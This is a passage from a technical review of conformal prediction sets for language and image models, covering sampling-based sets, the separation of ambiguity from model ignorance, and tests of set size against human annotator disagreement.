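When a model writes its own answers, there is no list of options to score, so researchers commonly sample several answers to the same question and treat those as the candidates. Ye and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, with a coverage target of 90%. They scored each answer by its perplexity (how improbable its wording is under the model) and counted it as right if it exactly matched a recorded answer.

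| Model | Average size | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 2.40 | 83.89 | 71.83 |
| Qwen-72B | 2.63 | 88.92 | 76.45 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.06 | 78.83 | 64.91 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.83 | 82.79 | 66.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.27 | 76.51 | 55.74 |

Every model misses the coverage target, because a set built from 20 samples can't contain a correct answer that the model never produced. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the share of questions with at least one correct sample, and weaker models tend to fall further short.

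Llama-2-13B has smaller sets than Qwen-72B, but its coverage is 5 points lower, which makes the sizes hard to compare. At equal coverage, its sets would still be smaller only if each extra point of coverage added less than 0.046 answers to the average set. On MMLU, which has only four options, each point added about 0.05. The last points probably add more in free text, where they require answers that the model rarely gives. Qwen-72B is therefore probably the less uncertain of the two, despite its larger sets.

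Paraphrases distort the count in a different way. Suppose 20 samples contain "8" twelve times, "eight" five times and "the number eight" three times. These are three wordings of one answer, with frequencies of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. A LAC frequency cut-off of 0.10 gives a set of three, and a cut-off of 0.28 gives a set of one. Grouping the samples by meaning gives a single answer with frequency 1.00. The grouping has to happen before the cut-off is set, since it changes the scores as well as the count. One method puts two answers in the same group when a language model judges that each implies the other.

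Unless answers with the same meaning are grouped, a model that varies its phrasing looks more uncertain than one that repeats itself, and tasks with long answers look harder than tasks with short ones. Exact matching can also lower coverage by marking correct answers as wrong, such as "eight" when the recorded answer is "8".

### Deciding when to stop sampling

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the sampling itself. Their procedure builds each set as follows:

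1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below one threshold, or if its wording overlaps too much with an answer already in the set.
3. Otherwise add it, and compute a confidence score for the whole set.
4. Stop if that score reaches a further threshold or the budget of 20 samples runs out. If not, return to step 1.

If samples were independent and each were right with a known probability p, an error rate of α would require log α / log(1 − p) samples, rounded up. At p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, that is seven samples. Since p is unknown and varies between questions, Quach and colleagues try many combinations of the three thresholds on held-out examples. They keep those that pass a statistical test of the error rate, then choose the one that best balances small sets and few wasted samples. This guarantees, with 95% probability over the draw of held-out examples,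 that the sets contain at least one acceptable answer at the requested rate. If no combination passes, for instance because 20 samples are too few, the procedure reports failure.

On TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B, two methods that score a set by the probabilities of its answers gave sets less than half as large as counting samples did, averaged over the achievable error rates. So in free text, as with LAC and APS, the same model can have very different average set sizes depending on the scoring method. The overlap check also compares words rather than meanings, so it keeps both "8" and "eight" because they share no words. "The heart is enlarged" and "the heart is not enlarged" overlap almost completely, despite their opposite meanings.

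### When the right answer may be missing

*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds the recorded answer to the candidates whenever the model did not produce it. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B and a requested coverage of 75%, this gave 74.5% coverage with 1.47 answers per set, against 76.5% and 2.26 for Conformal Language Modeling. The comparison isn't quite fair, because adding the recorded answer requires knowing it, which is possible on a benchmark but not for a new question. The reported coverage includes right answers that the model never gave, so a user would see lower coverage.

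*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) offers a more usable solution. It adds a candidate, "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers that the model has not produced. A set with this candidate always covers the right answer but gives the user very little information, so the method is designed to include it as rarely as possible.

The method relies on the missing mass, the probability that the right answer is not among the samples so far. The classical Good-Turing estimate of it is the share of samples whose answer occurred exactly once. If one answer appears 15 times in 20 samples and five others appear once each, the estimate is 5/20, or 25%. The method keeps sampling a question as long as another sample is likely to reduce the missing mass noticeably, so more samples go to questions where new answers still turn up. It then scores sampled answers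 as LAC does and gives "Everything Else" a score of 2 minus the missing mass. Since that score is always at least 1, "Everything Else" enters a set only after all the sampled answers have, and it enters first for the questions with the largest missing mass.

This restores the coverage guarantee at any requested level, including levels too high for the samples alone to reach. In experiments on three open-ended tasks with two language models, Noorani and colleagues found that their method produced significantly fewer uninformative sets than earlier sampling methods.

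The estimated missing mass measures how likely the model is to give a new answer. This equals the chance that the right answer is missing only if the model's distribution is the true one. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has an estimated missing mass of zero, even though the right answer is missing. Calibration still protects average coverage, but only by adding "Everything Else" to more sets. Paraphrases can make the estimate too high. If the five answers above that each appeared once were rewordings of the common one, the estimate would be 25% although the model had said nothing new.

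When prediction sets can include "Everything Else" as an element, their average size is not enough to describe them. A set with two sampled answers and "Everything Else" has three elements, but it rules out only the sampled answers it omits. Comparing models therefore requires both the share of sets that contain "Everything Else" and the average size of the sets that don't.

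## Why ambiguity and ignorance can give the same set

Ambiguity and ignorance can produce identical prediction sets. The earlier synonym and capital-city questions show how, when each kind makes up a whole task.

### Two tasks with identical sets

In the synonym task, both options are correct on every question, and the recorded answer is equally likely to be either. In the capital task, only one of the two cities is correct, and the model has no information about which. The model gives each option a probability of 0.50 on every question in both tasks.

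The recorded answer of every held-out example therefore has a probability of 0.50, so LAC keeps both answers and the average set size is 2. Randomised APS at α = 0.1 gives an average of 1.8 in both tasks.

The two tasks differ in the true distribution of answers, p*. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define a model's total uncertainty about a question as the cross-entropy between p* and the model's probabilities p, which splits into two parts:

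−Σ p*(y) log p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

The entropy of the true distribution, H(p*) = −Σ p*(y) log p*(y), measures ambiguity and is zero when only one answer can be right. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*(y) log(p*(y)/p(y)), measures ignorance and is zero when the model's probabilities are the true ones. With natural logarithms, log 2 is about 0.69.

| Task | p* | p | Ambiguity | Ignorance | Total | LAC set size |
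|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | .50, .50 | .50, .50 | log 2 | 0 | log 2 | 2 |
| Capitals | 1, 0 | .50, .50 | 0 | log 2 | log 2 | 2 |

An evaluation normally has the model's probabilities and one recorded answer for each question. In both tasks the probabilities are always 0.50 and 0.50, and the recorded answer is equally likely to be either option. The joint distribution of probabilities and answers is therefore the same in both tasks, and so is the distribution of any statistic computed from them, including set size at any α, coverage, accuracy and log loss. A larger test set wouldn't distinguish the tasks, but a second, independent label for each question would, because two labellers would disagree on half of the synonym questions and on none of the capital questions.

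Calibration doesn't distinguish ambiguity from ignorance either, since the model is perfectly calibrated in both tasks. For any calibrated model, the average total uncertainty equals the average entropy of the model's probabilities. That total could be all ambiguity, all ignorance or any mixture. A test with 30% synonym questions and 70% capital questions would produce the same results as either task alone.

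Zargarbashi and colleagues show the same effect with generated data. They placed a test point midway between clusters of points from different classes, then moved the clusters towards it. Ignorance at the test point fell because more data lay nearby, while ambiguity rose because the classes overlapped more. The model's probabilities at that point stayed evenly split among the classes throughout, so their entropy did not change.

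### When every question has one right answer

Tests of uncertainty measures mostly use questions with a single right answer, and many measures do well on them. Tomov and colleagues explain why with two theorems. If only one answer can be right, ambiguity is zero and ignorance equals −log p(right answer).

Their first theorem concerns spread-out probabilities, which cannot give any answer, including the right one, a high probability. If a model's probabilities over two options have an entropy of log 2, each option has a probability of 0.50 and ignorance is 0.69. With four options, the same entropy allows a top probability of at most 0.81, so ignorance is at least −log 0.81 = 0.21.

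A similar argument works for LAC sets. If a set contains k answers, each with probability at least t, no answer can have probability above 1 − (k − 1)t. With t = 0.28, as in the earlier worked example, ignorance is at least −log 0.72 = 0.33 for a set of two and at least −log 0.44 = 0.82 for a set of three. Large sets are therefore evidence of ignorance on tests with one right answer per question.

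The converse holds only with high probability, because a model can be confident and wrong. Their second theorem limits how often this happens. If a model gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.95 and is wrong, its log loss on that question is at least −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0. If its average loss over all questions is 0.2, it can make such errors on at most 0.2/3.0 ≈ 6.7% of them. If it is this confident on 80% of questions, at most about 8% of its confident answers are wrong.

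Coverage similarly limits how often small prediction sets can be wrong. If 80% of sets have one answer and overall coverage is 90%, at most 0.10/0.80 = 12.5% of the one-answer sets can be wrong.

### When several answers can be right

Both theorems assume zero ambiguity. Tomov and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, the model's probabilities cannot be used to determine its ignorance. For any probabilities p over K answers, one possible true distribution gives zero ignorance and another gives at least log K.

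If p* = p, ignorance is zero. If p* instead puts all its probability on the answer least likely under p, ignorance is −log of that answer's probability under p, which is at least log K because the smallest of K probabilities can't exceed 1/K. Any function of p alone has the same value in both cases.

Once the cut-off is fixed, the size of a question's prediction set is a function of p, so the result applies to it. But the cut-off is calculated from recorded answers, which the proof doesn't cover. If the least likely answer were right on every question, the cut-off would change so that the sets included nearly every answer. The proof alone therefore leaves open whether average set size, which depends on the recorded answers, could separate ambiguity from ignorance. The synonym and capital tasks show that it can't in general, because their recorded answers also have the same distribution.

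Comparing several models has a similar weakness. Researchers often treat disagreement within an ensemble (a group of models that answer the same question) as a sign of ignorance. Suppose three models each assign probability 1 to a different answer, which is the greatest possible disagreement. If all three answers are equally right, the average of the models' probabilities is p*, so the ensemble has no ignorance.

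### Tests on questions with known answer distributions

To measure how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues built two datasets of questions with several right answers, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553. They estimated p* for each question by counting how often English Wikipedia states each answer, and used a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 0.67 and 0.33.

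They estimated each model's probabilities by sampling 30 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. They tested whether standard uncertainty measures rank questions by true ignorance, KL(p*‖p). The score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with higher estimated uncertainty also has greater true ignorance, so guessing would score 0.50. The table gives the range over six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The ensemble combines three models at a time.

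| Uncertainty measure | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over groups of answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| 1 − probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

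Three other measures also did much worse on the ambiguous questions. Scores were somewhat higher on AmbigQA* than on MAQA*, largely because many AmbigQA* questions have one dominant answer.

Tomov and colleagues did not test prediction sets. The closest measure in the table is the second, which uses the same quantity as LAC's score. On MAQA*, it was no better than guessing for some models. Set size is a coarser summary of the same probabilities, so it is unlikely to do much better.

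On the most ambiguous questions, several measures even ranked cases with more ignorance below cases with less. Suppose heat, fuel and oxygen are equally common answers. A model that gives each a probability of one third has no ignorance, and at a LAC threshold of 0.28 its set contains all three answers. A model that gives heat 0.95 and the others 0.025 each has an ignorance of 1.38, but its set contains only heat.

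The problem may get worse as models improve. For Gemma 3 base models, the entropy measure's score on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 with 1 billion parameters to 0.93 with 27 billion, but on MAQA* it fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers, so their spread-out guesses reflect ignorance. Larger models know more of the answers, so more of the spread in their probabilities reflects ambiguity. By the same reasoning, a large set from a strong model is more likely to reflect an ambiguous question than a large set from a weak model is.

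The main weakness of the experiment is that it treats Wikipedia's answer frequencies as the truth. A model that answers "Elsa" 95% of the time and "Anna" 5% has an ignorance of 0.39 by this measure, even though both answers are correct. Failing to match those frequencies may not be ignorance in any ordinary sense. The researchers also give a listed answer a probability of 0.01 if it never appears in the 30 samples, so a model that always gives the same correct answer gets a high score for ignorance. Counting answers in two other text collections gave similar results, which addresses errors in the counts but not this objection. The proof about p and p* doesn't depend on how p* is estimated.

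### Ambiguity that doesn't enlarge the sets

So far, ambiguity has made sets larger, but it can also have no effect on them. Suppose 85% of the questions on a test are clear, and the model always gives the correct answer to these a probability of 0.95. The other 15% are ambiguous, and the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. These are the true probabilities, so the recorded answer is the first for 50% of the ambiguous questions, the second for 45% and something else for 5%.

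At α = 0.1, LAC needs to cover 90% of recorded answers. The clear questions contribute 85 percentage points of coverage, and the top answers to the ambiguous questions contribute another 7.5, for a total of 92.5%. The probability threshold is therefore 0.50, and every set has exactly one answer. At α = 0.05, LAC needs to cover 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.45 and the ambiguous questions get two answers each. The average set size rises to 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.15.

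| α | LAC bar | Size, clear questions | Size, ambiguous questions | Average size | Coverage of ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 | 1.15 | 95% |

At α = 0.1, all the permitted misses fall on the ambiguous questions. The average set size would stay at 1.00 until the ambiguous share passed 20%, then jump to about 1.2. Real probabilities vary more from question to question, so the change would be more gradual.

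Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that APS tends to spread coverage more evenly. In this example, randomised APS at α = 0.1 produces sets that average 1.80 answers for the ambiguous questions and 0.91 for the clear ones. The ambiguity is easy to see when the two averages are reported separately, but the overall average is only 1.04.

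Ambiguity can also disappear before the sets are built, if the model answers only one reading of an unclear question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name a sport. A model that assumes one sport may give the same name in all 20 samples, so the set has one answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found this pattern with Gemma 3 12B, whose uncertainty scores were lower for underspecified questions than for questions it answered wrongly. Questions with several valid answers instead raised the scores of correct responses.

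Instruction tuning seems to make this more common. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models' answers fell to zero on most questions, even when several answers were right. Small sets from a chat model are therefore weak evidence that a test's questions are clear.

### One cut-off for noise and model error

A question's set also depends on the other questions in the test, through the shared cut-off. Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, analyse this for models that predict a number. Let the true value be f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise, and let the model predict f̂(x). The model's own error is δ(x) = f(x) − f̂(x), and the score of a held-out example is

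R = |ε + δ(x)|.

A score of 2 can come from noise of 2 with a perfect model, a model error of 2 without noise, or a combination of the two. The cut-off is a high quantile of these scores pooled over all inputs. Sale and colleagues conclude that this cut-off can't show which source will cause a large error on a particular input. If both noise and model error are the same everywhere, the interval around each prediction at least has the right width. If they vary, an interval of constant width is too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

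They write that the same principles apply to classification, and an example shows how. Suppose a test has three kinds of question:

- On easy questions, the model gives the right answer 0.95.
- On medium questions, it gives the right answer 0.60 and a wrong one 0.35.
- On ambiguous questions, it gives two acceptable answers 0.50 and 0.30, and each is the recorded answer half of the time.

On a test with 70% easy and 30% medium questions, the LAC bar at α = 0.1 is 0.60 and every set has one answer. Replacing some of the easy questions with ambiguous ones makes the test 45% easy, 30% medium and 25% ambiguous. A bar of 0.50 would then cover only 45 + 30 + 12.5 = 87.5% of recorded answers, short of the required 90%, so the bar drops to 0.30. The set for every medium question now also includes its wrong answer, and the average set size rises from 1.00 to 1.55.

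The medium questions are unambiguous, and neither they nor the model's probabilities for them have changed. Their sets grew because of ambiguity elsewhere in the test, and this growth accounts for 0.30 of the 0.55 increase.

Ignorance would have the same effect. If each ambiguous question had only one right answer, and the model ranked it first in half of the cases and second in the rest, the bar and all the sets would be the same. So the size of a single question's set doesn't cleanly measure even that question's total uncertainty.

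### An upper limit on ambiguity

Small sets do limit how ambiguous a task can be. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, proved several such limits. The simplest is a form of Fano's inequality, which gave the lower bound on set size earlier:

H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α × E[log₂(K − size) | miss] + (1 − α + 1/(n+1)) × E[log₂ size | hit].

H(Y|X) is the ambiguity H(p*) averaged over all questions, in bits, and h(α) is the coin entropy from the earlier bound. A "hit" is a set that contains the recorded answer. This bound holds when α is below 0.5 and coverage lies within the usual two limits.

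The bound's terms correspond to the steps in describing the recorded answer to someone who has the prediction set. Saying whether the set contains the answer takes h(α) bits on average. Identifying the answer then takes at most log₂(size) bits if it is in the set, and at most log₂(K − size) bits if it isn't. The ambiguity can't exceed the average length of this description.

With four options, α = 0.1 and many held-out examples, the limit is 0.63 bits if every set has one answer, 1.47 bits if every set has two and 1.90 bits if every set has three, out of a possible 2 bits. A task reaches the 0.63-bit limit if the top answer to every question is right 90% of the time and the other three share the remaining 10% equally. A test can therefore be quite ambiguous even if every set has one answer.

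The bound is only an upper limit on ambiguity, so large sets don't show that a task is ambiguous. In the synonym and capital tasks, every set has two answers, including the recorded one, so only the last term remains and the limit is 1 bit. The synonym task has exactly 1 bit of ambiguity, while the capital task has none.

The bound also doesn't measure a model's ignorance, because H(Y|X) is a property of the task. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses the bound to justify preferring methods with smaller sets, since smaller sets at a comparable miss rate give a tighter limit on the remaining uncertainty. They do, but a tighter limit doesn't mean the ambiguity itself is lower. If one model's sets average 1.5 answers and another's average 2.5 on the same questions, H(Y|X) is the same for both.

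Ambiguity changes when the input changes. Correia and colleagues trained a classifier on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters, and then told it whether each image showed a digit, a capital or a small letter. At α = 0.01, average LAC set size fell from 2.06 to 1.06, and accuracy rose from 86% to 98%. Some of the fall in set size probably came from removing real ambiguity, since a handwritten O can look just like a zero. But the extra information would also help a classifier that had failed to learn to tell two distinguishable characters apart, so the fall doesn't show how much of the original set size was due to ambiguity.

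### Set size as a measure of total uncertainty

A natural defence of set size is that it was only meant to measure total uncertainty. Chau and colleagues describe the uncertainty scores they derive from conformal prediction as summaries of "total conformal uncertainty". These scores combine uncertainty from variation in the labels, errors in the model and the limited number of held-out examples, which Chau and colleagues do not try to separate. Correia and colleagues likewise describe set size as encoding a general notion of uncertainty.

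*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) instead argues that set size should mainly capture ambiguity, because a single list of probabilities can't indicate how wrong it might be, though it adds that nobody has formalised the connection. The premise is right, and Javanmardi and colleagues make the same point about single predicted distributions. But ignorance can still affect set size even if the model can't indicate it. In the capital task, ignorance alone explains the second answer in every set. Comparisons with human annotators, such as Hagos and Lundström's, also found that sets capture ambiguity only to a limited extent.

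Zhang and Bates provide a precise version of the defence. Their loss, described earlier, counts 1 for each answer in a set plus 1/λ for a miss. They define "conformal entropy" as the lowest average loss that any sets could achieve with the true probabilities, and a divergence as the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead. For LAC sets with a probability bar of λ, this gives

average set size + miss rate/λ = conformal entropy + divergence.

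In the synonym and capital tasks, λ is 0.50, the sets have two answers and there are no misses, so the left side is 2. For the synonym task, the right side is 2 + 0, because no choice of sets has a lower loss. For the capital task, it is 1 + 1, because a set containing only the correct capital would be enough to avoid a miss. Set size, with a correction for misses, is therefore the sum of an unavoidable part and a part due to the model. Calculating the two parts separately requires p*.

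The defence is sound for someone who wants a shortlist that contains the recorded answer, since the length of the list matters more to them than the reason for it. It doesn't support the usual reading of a benchmark, which treats a large average set size as a sign that a model lacks knowledge. The reason for a set's size also matters for predicting errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity to uncertainty scores improved predictions of a model's mistakes for every model and dataset it tested.

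Comparing two models on the same questions avoids part of the problem, because H(p*) is the same for both. The difference between their average log losses is then exactly the difference in their ignorance, even with one label per question. For set size, the conformal entropy cancels only approximately, because it depends on the cut-off λ and each model has its own λ. Between different tasks, the entropies don't cancel, so a model can have larger sets on the task where it has less ignorance if that task's questions have more acceptable answers.

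## Testing set size against human disagreement

With only one label per input, researchers can't separate ambiguity from ignorance, but several labels can help. Some datasets record the labels that many people gave each input, and researchers use them to test whether set size reflects ambiguity. If it does, inputs that people label differently should have larger sets.

The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how inputs rank by set size with how they rank by human disagreement. It is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Even a good model should score below 1, because a model's lack of knowledge also enlarges sets and varies from input to input. A high correlation wouldn't prove that ambiguity caused the large sets, because the inputs people disagree on may also be ones the model has learned little about.

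### Eight image networks on four datasets

Hagos and Lundström trained eight image classifiers from scratch on each of four datasets and built prediction sets with LAC, APS and RAPS. They used α = 0.1 for ImageNet-ReaL and α = 0.05 for the other three datasets, and excluded empty sets from the correlations.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Annotators | Images with more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
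| CIFAR-10H | small photos of animals and vehicles | 10 | about 50 per image | 56% |
| MLRSNet | satellite and aerial photos | 46 | listed as 50 | 97% |
| FER+ | faces showing emotions | 7 | about 9 per image | 70% |
| ImageNet-ReaL | photos of objects and animals | 1,000 | 5 per image | 16% |

The measure of human disagreement is the number of distinct labels that people gave each image. The table below shows the range of correlations between this number and set size across the eight networks.

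| Dataset | LAC | APS | RAPS | Average set size, LAC and APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 1.04, 1.34 |
| MLRSNet | −0.01 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 1.34, 1.77 |
| FER+ | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 1.53, 2.19 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 2.24, 9.38 |

Set size followed the networks' own uncertainty much more closely than it followed human disagreement. For APS on FER+ and ImageNet-ReaL, its correlation with the entropy of the softmax probabilities was between 0.88 and 0.95, as expected, since APS builds the sets from those probabilities. The weaker relationship is between the probabilities and human opinion, so replacing set size with another summary of the same probabilities probably wouldn't help much.

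Hagos and Lundström's evidence that set size often fails to reflect ambiguity is good on some of the datasets and poor on others.

### How much the weak correlations prove

The near-zero correlations on MLRSNet are poor evidence about whether set size tracks human disagreement, because an image's labels are not competing answers. Their number mostly depends on how much there is in the picture. In *MLRSNet*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2020) assigned each image to one of 46 scene categories and separately listed the things visible in it, using 60 other labels. An image has five of these on average, according to *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022). One image in Hagos and Lundström's paper has the category "airplane" and the human labels airplane, airport, buildings, cars, pavement and trees. Cars, pavement and trees are not among the 46 categories, so no prediction set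 could include them.

Hagos and Lundström argue that people asked for a single label might call such an image either "airport" or "airplane". That is plausible, but the MLRSNet annotators listed everything they saw. The figure of 50 annotators also seems to refer to the whole team, which Qi and colleagues put at more than 50, rather than to the number of people who labelled each image.

On CIFAR-10H, the LAC sets hardly vary in size. The networks are right about 94% of the time and the target coverage is 95%, so one answer is nearly always enough. If 4% of images get two answers and the rest get one, the rank correlation can't exceed about 0.35, even when those 4% are exactly the images with the most human labels. The observed maximum of 0.15 is low even compared with that limit. APS gives a fairer test because its sets average 1.34 answers. If a third of the images get two answers, the limit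 is above 0.8, but the correlations reach only 0.26.

Counting distinct labels also treats a slip as real disagreement. If 49 people label an image "cat" and one person presses the wrong key, the image has two labels, the same number as an image that splits people 25 to 25. If each annotator slips 1% of the time, about 40% of clear images will get at least one stray label from 50 annotators.

Hagos and Lundström therefore repeated the test with the entropy of the human labels, which is 1 bit for an even split between two labels but only 0.14 bits for a 49-to-1 split. They could do this only for CIFAR-10H and FER+, the two datasets that record how many people chose each label. The correlations rose slightly, to between 0.03 and 0.27 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.19 and 0.46 on FER+. The problem partly remains, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the images, so an image with one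 stray vote still ranks above every unanimous image.

Another limitation is that the networks learned from a single label per image. If that label is the majority's choice, training pushes the network to give it a probability of 1, however divided people were. A network that learned this perfectly would return a set of one label for every image. The correlations may therefore be weak partly because of the training labels rather than conformal prediction.

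Hagos and Lundström tried to exclude ignorance from the comparison by checking that the networks were well calibrated, and found a median calibration error of 0.024. But a perfectly calibrated model can still be ignorant, as in the capital-city example, so good calibration doesn't show that ambiguity was the main source of uncertainty.

The paper also compares the contents of the sets with the human labels. On CIFAR-10H, the sets contained about two-thirds of the labels that people had given. The paper reports that only about 10% of the sets matched the human labels exactly, but this column appears to have been swapped with the one for Hamming loss, the share of classes on which the set and the human labels differ. On ImageNet-ReaL, the reported share of exact matches is 0.012 for the network whose APS sets average 12.7 answers and 0.005 for the one whose sets average 6.1, as one would expect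 if these figures were the share of wrong classes out of 1,000. With the columns exchanged, about 43% of the LAC sets on CIFAR-10H match exactly. Since 44% of the images have only one human label, nearly all of these matches could be on images with no disagreement.

### The same test on language

Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, ran a similar test on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They averaged LAC set sizes over groups of models and compared them with the entropy of the human labels. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.38 on SNLI, a collection of such sentence pairs, and between −0.02 and 0.18 on MNLI, a more varied collection.

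Measures that also used the recorded answer correlated more strongly with human disagreement on SNLI, at up to 0.44. One of them is the share of models that get a question wrong, which rises when models are confidently wrong. Set size is small whenever models are confident, whether they are right or wrong. Mickus and colleagues found that models failed more often on pairs that divided people, so set size misses some of the disagreement.

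They also tested whether training on single labels weakened the correlation between set size and human disagreement. On DynaSent, a dataset of sentences that people had rated as positive, negative or neutral, they trained some models on the majority label and others on the full split of votes. At α = 0.05, training on the split raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.19 for models with about a billion parameters and from 0.11 to 0.12 for smaller ones. Single-label training therefore explains some of the weakness, but apparently not most of it. The measure of human disagreement is also noisy, since each sentence has only five votes.

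Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. One of their measures is the number of tokens needed to reach a total probability such as 0.90, which resembles the size of an APS set whose cut-off was chosen in advance rather than using held-out examples. Across their measures, model uncertainty generally had a weak to moderate positive correlation with human uncertainty, and instruction tuning weakened the correlation.

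Disagreement is an imperfect measure of ambiguity because people can also disagree when some of them don't know the answer. This is the likely reason for disagreement in one dataset, which has 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults answered by choosing among four options. Another dataset asks for opinions and preferences, where disagreement is real variation in the answer. A correlation between set size and human entropy therefore means something different for each dataset.

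In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on content moderation judgments, such as hate speech and offensiveness, and found that conformal scores rose with annotator disagreement. They used the scores themselves, not set size. Each score measures the mismatch between the model's prediction and one annotator's label, so disagreement can raise the average score even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.90 and "mild" 0.05 for each of two comments. The average LAC score is 0.10 for a comment that every annotator labels "offensive" and 0.525 for one that annotators split evenly between the two labels. Lai and colleagues also found that the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a label that no annotator had picked.

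### Coverage of the vote or of opinion

Human labels are used to check the finished sets, but they also affect how large the sets are, because the cut-off is chosen using labelled held-out examples.

Most datasets keep one label per input, often the majority's choice. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* that the coverage guarantee then applies to the majority label. Suppose that on every image, six of ten experts choose one label and the other four all choose another. A model that always predicts the majority label covers 100% of the majority labels with one label per set, but those sets contain only 60% of the experts' choices.

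Stutz and colleagues call this second figure aggregated coverage, the average share of expert opinion that falls inside the set. Majority voting removes the disagreement from the held-out labels, so the cut-off can be strict and the sets small even when experts are deeply divided.

### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws random labels from the experts' opinions instead of using the vote. Its basic version has these steps:

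1. Turn the experts' labels for each of the n held-out examples into probabilities. Six votes for A and four for B become 0.6 and 0.4.
2. Draw m labels at random from these probabilities for each example.
3. Find the probability that the model gives to each drawn label, which yields mn numbers.
4. Sort the numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌊αm(n+1)⌋ − m + 1 as the bar. The brackets mean "round down".
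5. For a new input, keep every answer whose probability is at or above the bar.

With 99 held-out examples, ten draws each and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest of 990 probabilities. With one draw each, it is the 10th smallest of 99, as in ordinary LAC.

Doctors often give a ranked list of possible diagnoses, so step 1 needs a rule for combining lists. Stutz and colleagues give a doctor's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, with tied conditions sharing the weight of their rank. They then add up each condition's weights across doctors and rescale the totals to sum to 1. If one doctor lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists only psoriasis, the totals are 1 for eczema and 1.5 for psoriasis, which become 0.4 and 0.6.

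If one expert label is drawn at random for each held-out example, the usual coverage guarantee of 1 − α holds, because a new input labeled the same way is exchangeable with the held-out examples. But the coverage then depends heavily on which labels were drawn. Drawing m labels per example reduces this variation but breaks exchangeability, because each held-out input appears m times and the new input only once.

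The proof for several draws works with p-values. In each round of drawing, an answer's p-value is

(1 + number of drawn labels whose probability is no higher than the answer's) / (n + 1).

Steps 4 and 5 are equivalent to keeping the answers whose average p-value over the m rounds is above α. In any one round, the probability that the right answer's p-value is at or below α is at most α. The rounds share the same held-out inputs, so their p-values are dependent. By the standard result for averages of dependent p-values, the probability that the right answer's average is at or below α is at most 2α. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 1 − 2α, or 80% at α = 0.1, although Stutz and colleagues observed coverage close to 1 − α in their experiments.

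A second version sets aside some held-out examples to estimate how the averaged p-values are distributed, which brings its guarantee closer to the original. Its coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that the estimate is off by more than the margin the method allows for. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 89.1%. Stutz and colleagues saw no significant difference in set size with this correction, but the margin can be large when examples are scarce. With 500 examples set aside and δ = 0.01, it is about 7 percentage points, so the method excludes an answer only if its estimated p-value is below roughly 0.03 instead of 0.10.

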